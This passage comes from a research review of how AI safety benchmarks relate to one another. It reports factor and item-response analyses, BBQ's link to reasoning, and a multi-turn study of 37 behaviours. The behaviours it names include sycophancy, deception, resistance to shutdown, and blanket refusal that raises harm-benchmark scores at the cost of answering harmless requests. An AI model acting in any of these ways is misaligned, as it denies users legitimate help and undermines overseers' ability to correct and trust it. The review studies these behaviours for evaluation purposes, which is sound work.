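| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

The first three benchmarks in the top row reward refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that did well on those two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A model can raise its HarmBench score by refusing more requests of every kind, and an average over all the benchmarks would hide the resulting drop in its OR-Bench-Hard score.

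The other two factors are less secure. Each rests on only two benchmarks, and one version of the test for the number of factors supported two instead of three. Another doubt is that the three factors coincide exactly with the three ways of scoring in the table's last column, the kind of method effect that Campbell and Fiske's table is designed to detect. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may group together partly because matching set phrases makes the same mistakes on both. Rescoring all the replies with one judge would show how much of the structure remains.

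*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) calls validity checks across safety benchmarks ill-posed because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. That is a good reason not to require a test of phishing requests to agree with a test of medical advice, but two tests of the same disposition should still agree.

A single benchmark can also measure a mix of traits, which auditing its individual questions can reveal. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applied multidimensional IRT to 100 open models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using information about what each benchmark was for, it found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety.

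Most benchmarks measured what they were meant to measure, but BBQ, a test of social bias that evaluators often group with safety tests, did not. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost zero with safety. Many of its questions require keeping track of who did what, so wrong answers may reflect poor reasoning instead of bias. In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text were much less related to safety than the other questions were. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts measured safety, while the harmless ones mostly measured reasoning.

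An evaluator could audit the 40 pushback probes in the same way. If holding firm on the five ethanol probes correlates more strongly with chemistry knowledge than with steadiness in the other seven scenarios, the ethanol scenario needs replacing.

In Ai2's tests, the method correctly predicted 79% of answers to questions it had not seen a model answer, compared with 70% for a forecast based on the model's average benchmark score. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models on held-out questions. A more detailed statistical model of the questions may help an evaluator understand what they measure without improving the ranking.

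The strongest evidence for one general trait comes from Petrova and Burden's *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026). They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, deception and resistance to shutdown. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 to 5.

Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.54, and the first principal component (the weighted sum that captures the most variation) explained 60.2% of the variation, against 7.8% for the second. This supports a strong common dimension in these data. The exact composition of that dimension is uncertain because there were fewer models than behaviours. The analysis also doesn't separate the general trait from traits specific to each category, as a bifactor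 model would.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative weight (−0.11). Petrova and Burden suggest that it may conflict with general alignment, but a weight that small is hard to distinguish from zero with 24 models.

### Why the results differ

The use of self-reports explains part of the disagreement. Self-reports predicted behaviour poorly in three studies, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* found a similar mismatch across 25 models. It turned questionnaire items directly into scenarios, so a difference in subject matter is less likely to explain the mismatch. But self-reports can't explain why Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found several factors and Petrova and Burden found one, since both studied what models do.

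Their scoring rules probably matter more. HarmBench gives full credit for a refusal and OR-Bench-Hard takes credit away for one, so a tendency to refuse pushes the two scores apart. Petrova and Burden's judge gives the top mark only to replies that are both appropriate and helpful, so a model gains little by refusing everything. Each score therefore combines caution and usefulness, which hides the conflict between them. Using one judge for all 37 behaviours may also raise the correlations, if the judge favours a certain style of reply. The judge's scores correlated 0.84 with people's on a sample of 50 scenarios, which limits this concern, but the judge and the human raters rarely agreed on which faults a reply contained.

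The choice of benchmarks also affects the factors. In the analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which included no reasoning benchmarks, harmless prompts that look harmful measured refusal strictness in reverse. In Ai2's analysis, such prompts mostly measured reasoning, as the six reasoning benchmarks it included gave them a reasoning dimension to align with. The two analyses also used different models, and Ai2's were all open models released by March 2025.

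The range of models may matter most for the general factor. Petrova and Burden's sample runs from small open models to the best commercial systems of early 2026. More capable models may do better on almost every behaviour because they understand the situation better, or because their developers spend more on safety training. Among the 19 models with a published capability index, that index correlated 0.72 with the general factor, so it accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor.

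We can estimate what would be left among equally capable models. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, it contributes 0.54 × 0.72², or 0.28, to the average correlation of 0.54. The correlation with capability held constant is then

(0.54 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) = 0.36

The association is still real, but it is a much weaker basis for predicting one behaviour from another. The pushback test needs the same adjustment. Before treating a correlation between θ and conduct on the bug task as evidence of steadiness, the evaluator should check that it holds among models that were equally accurate before anyone challenged them.
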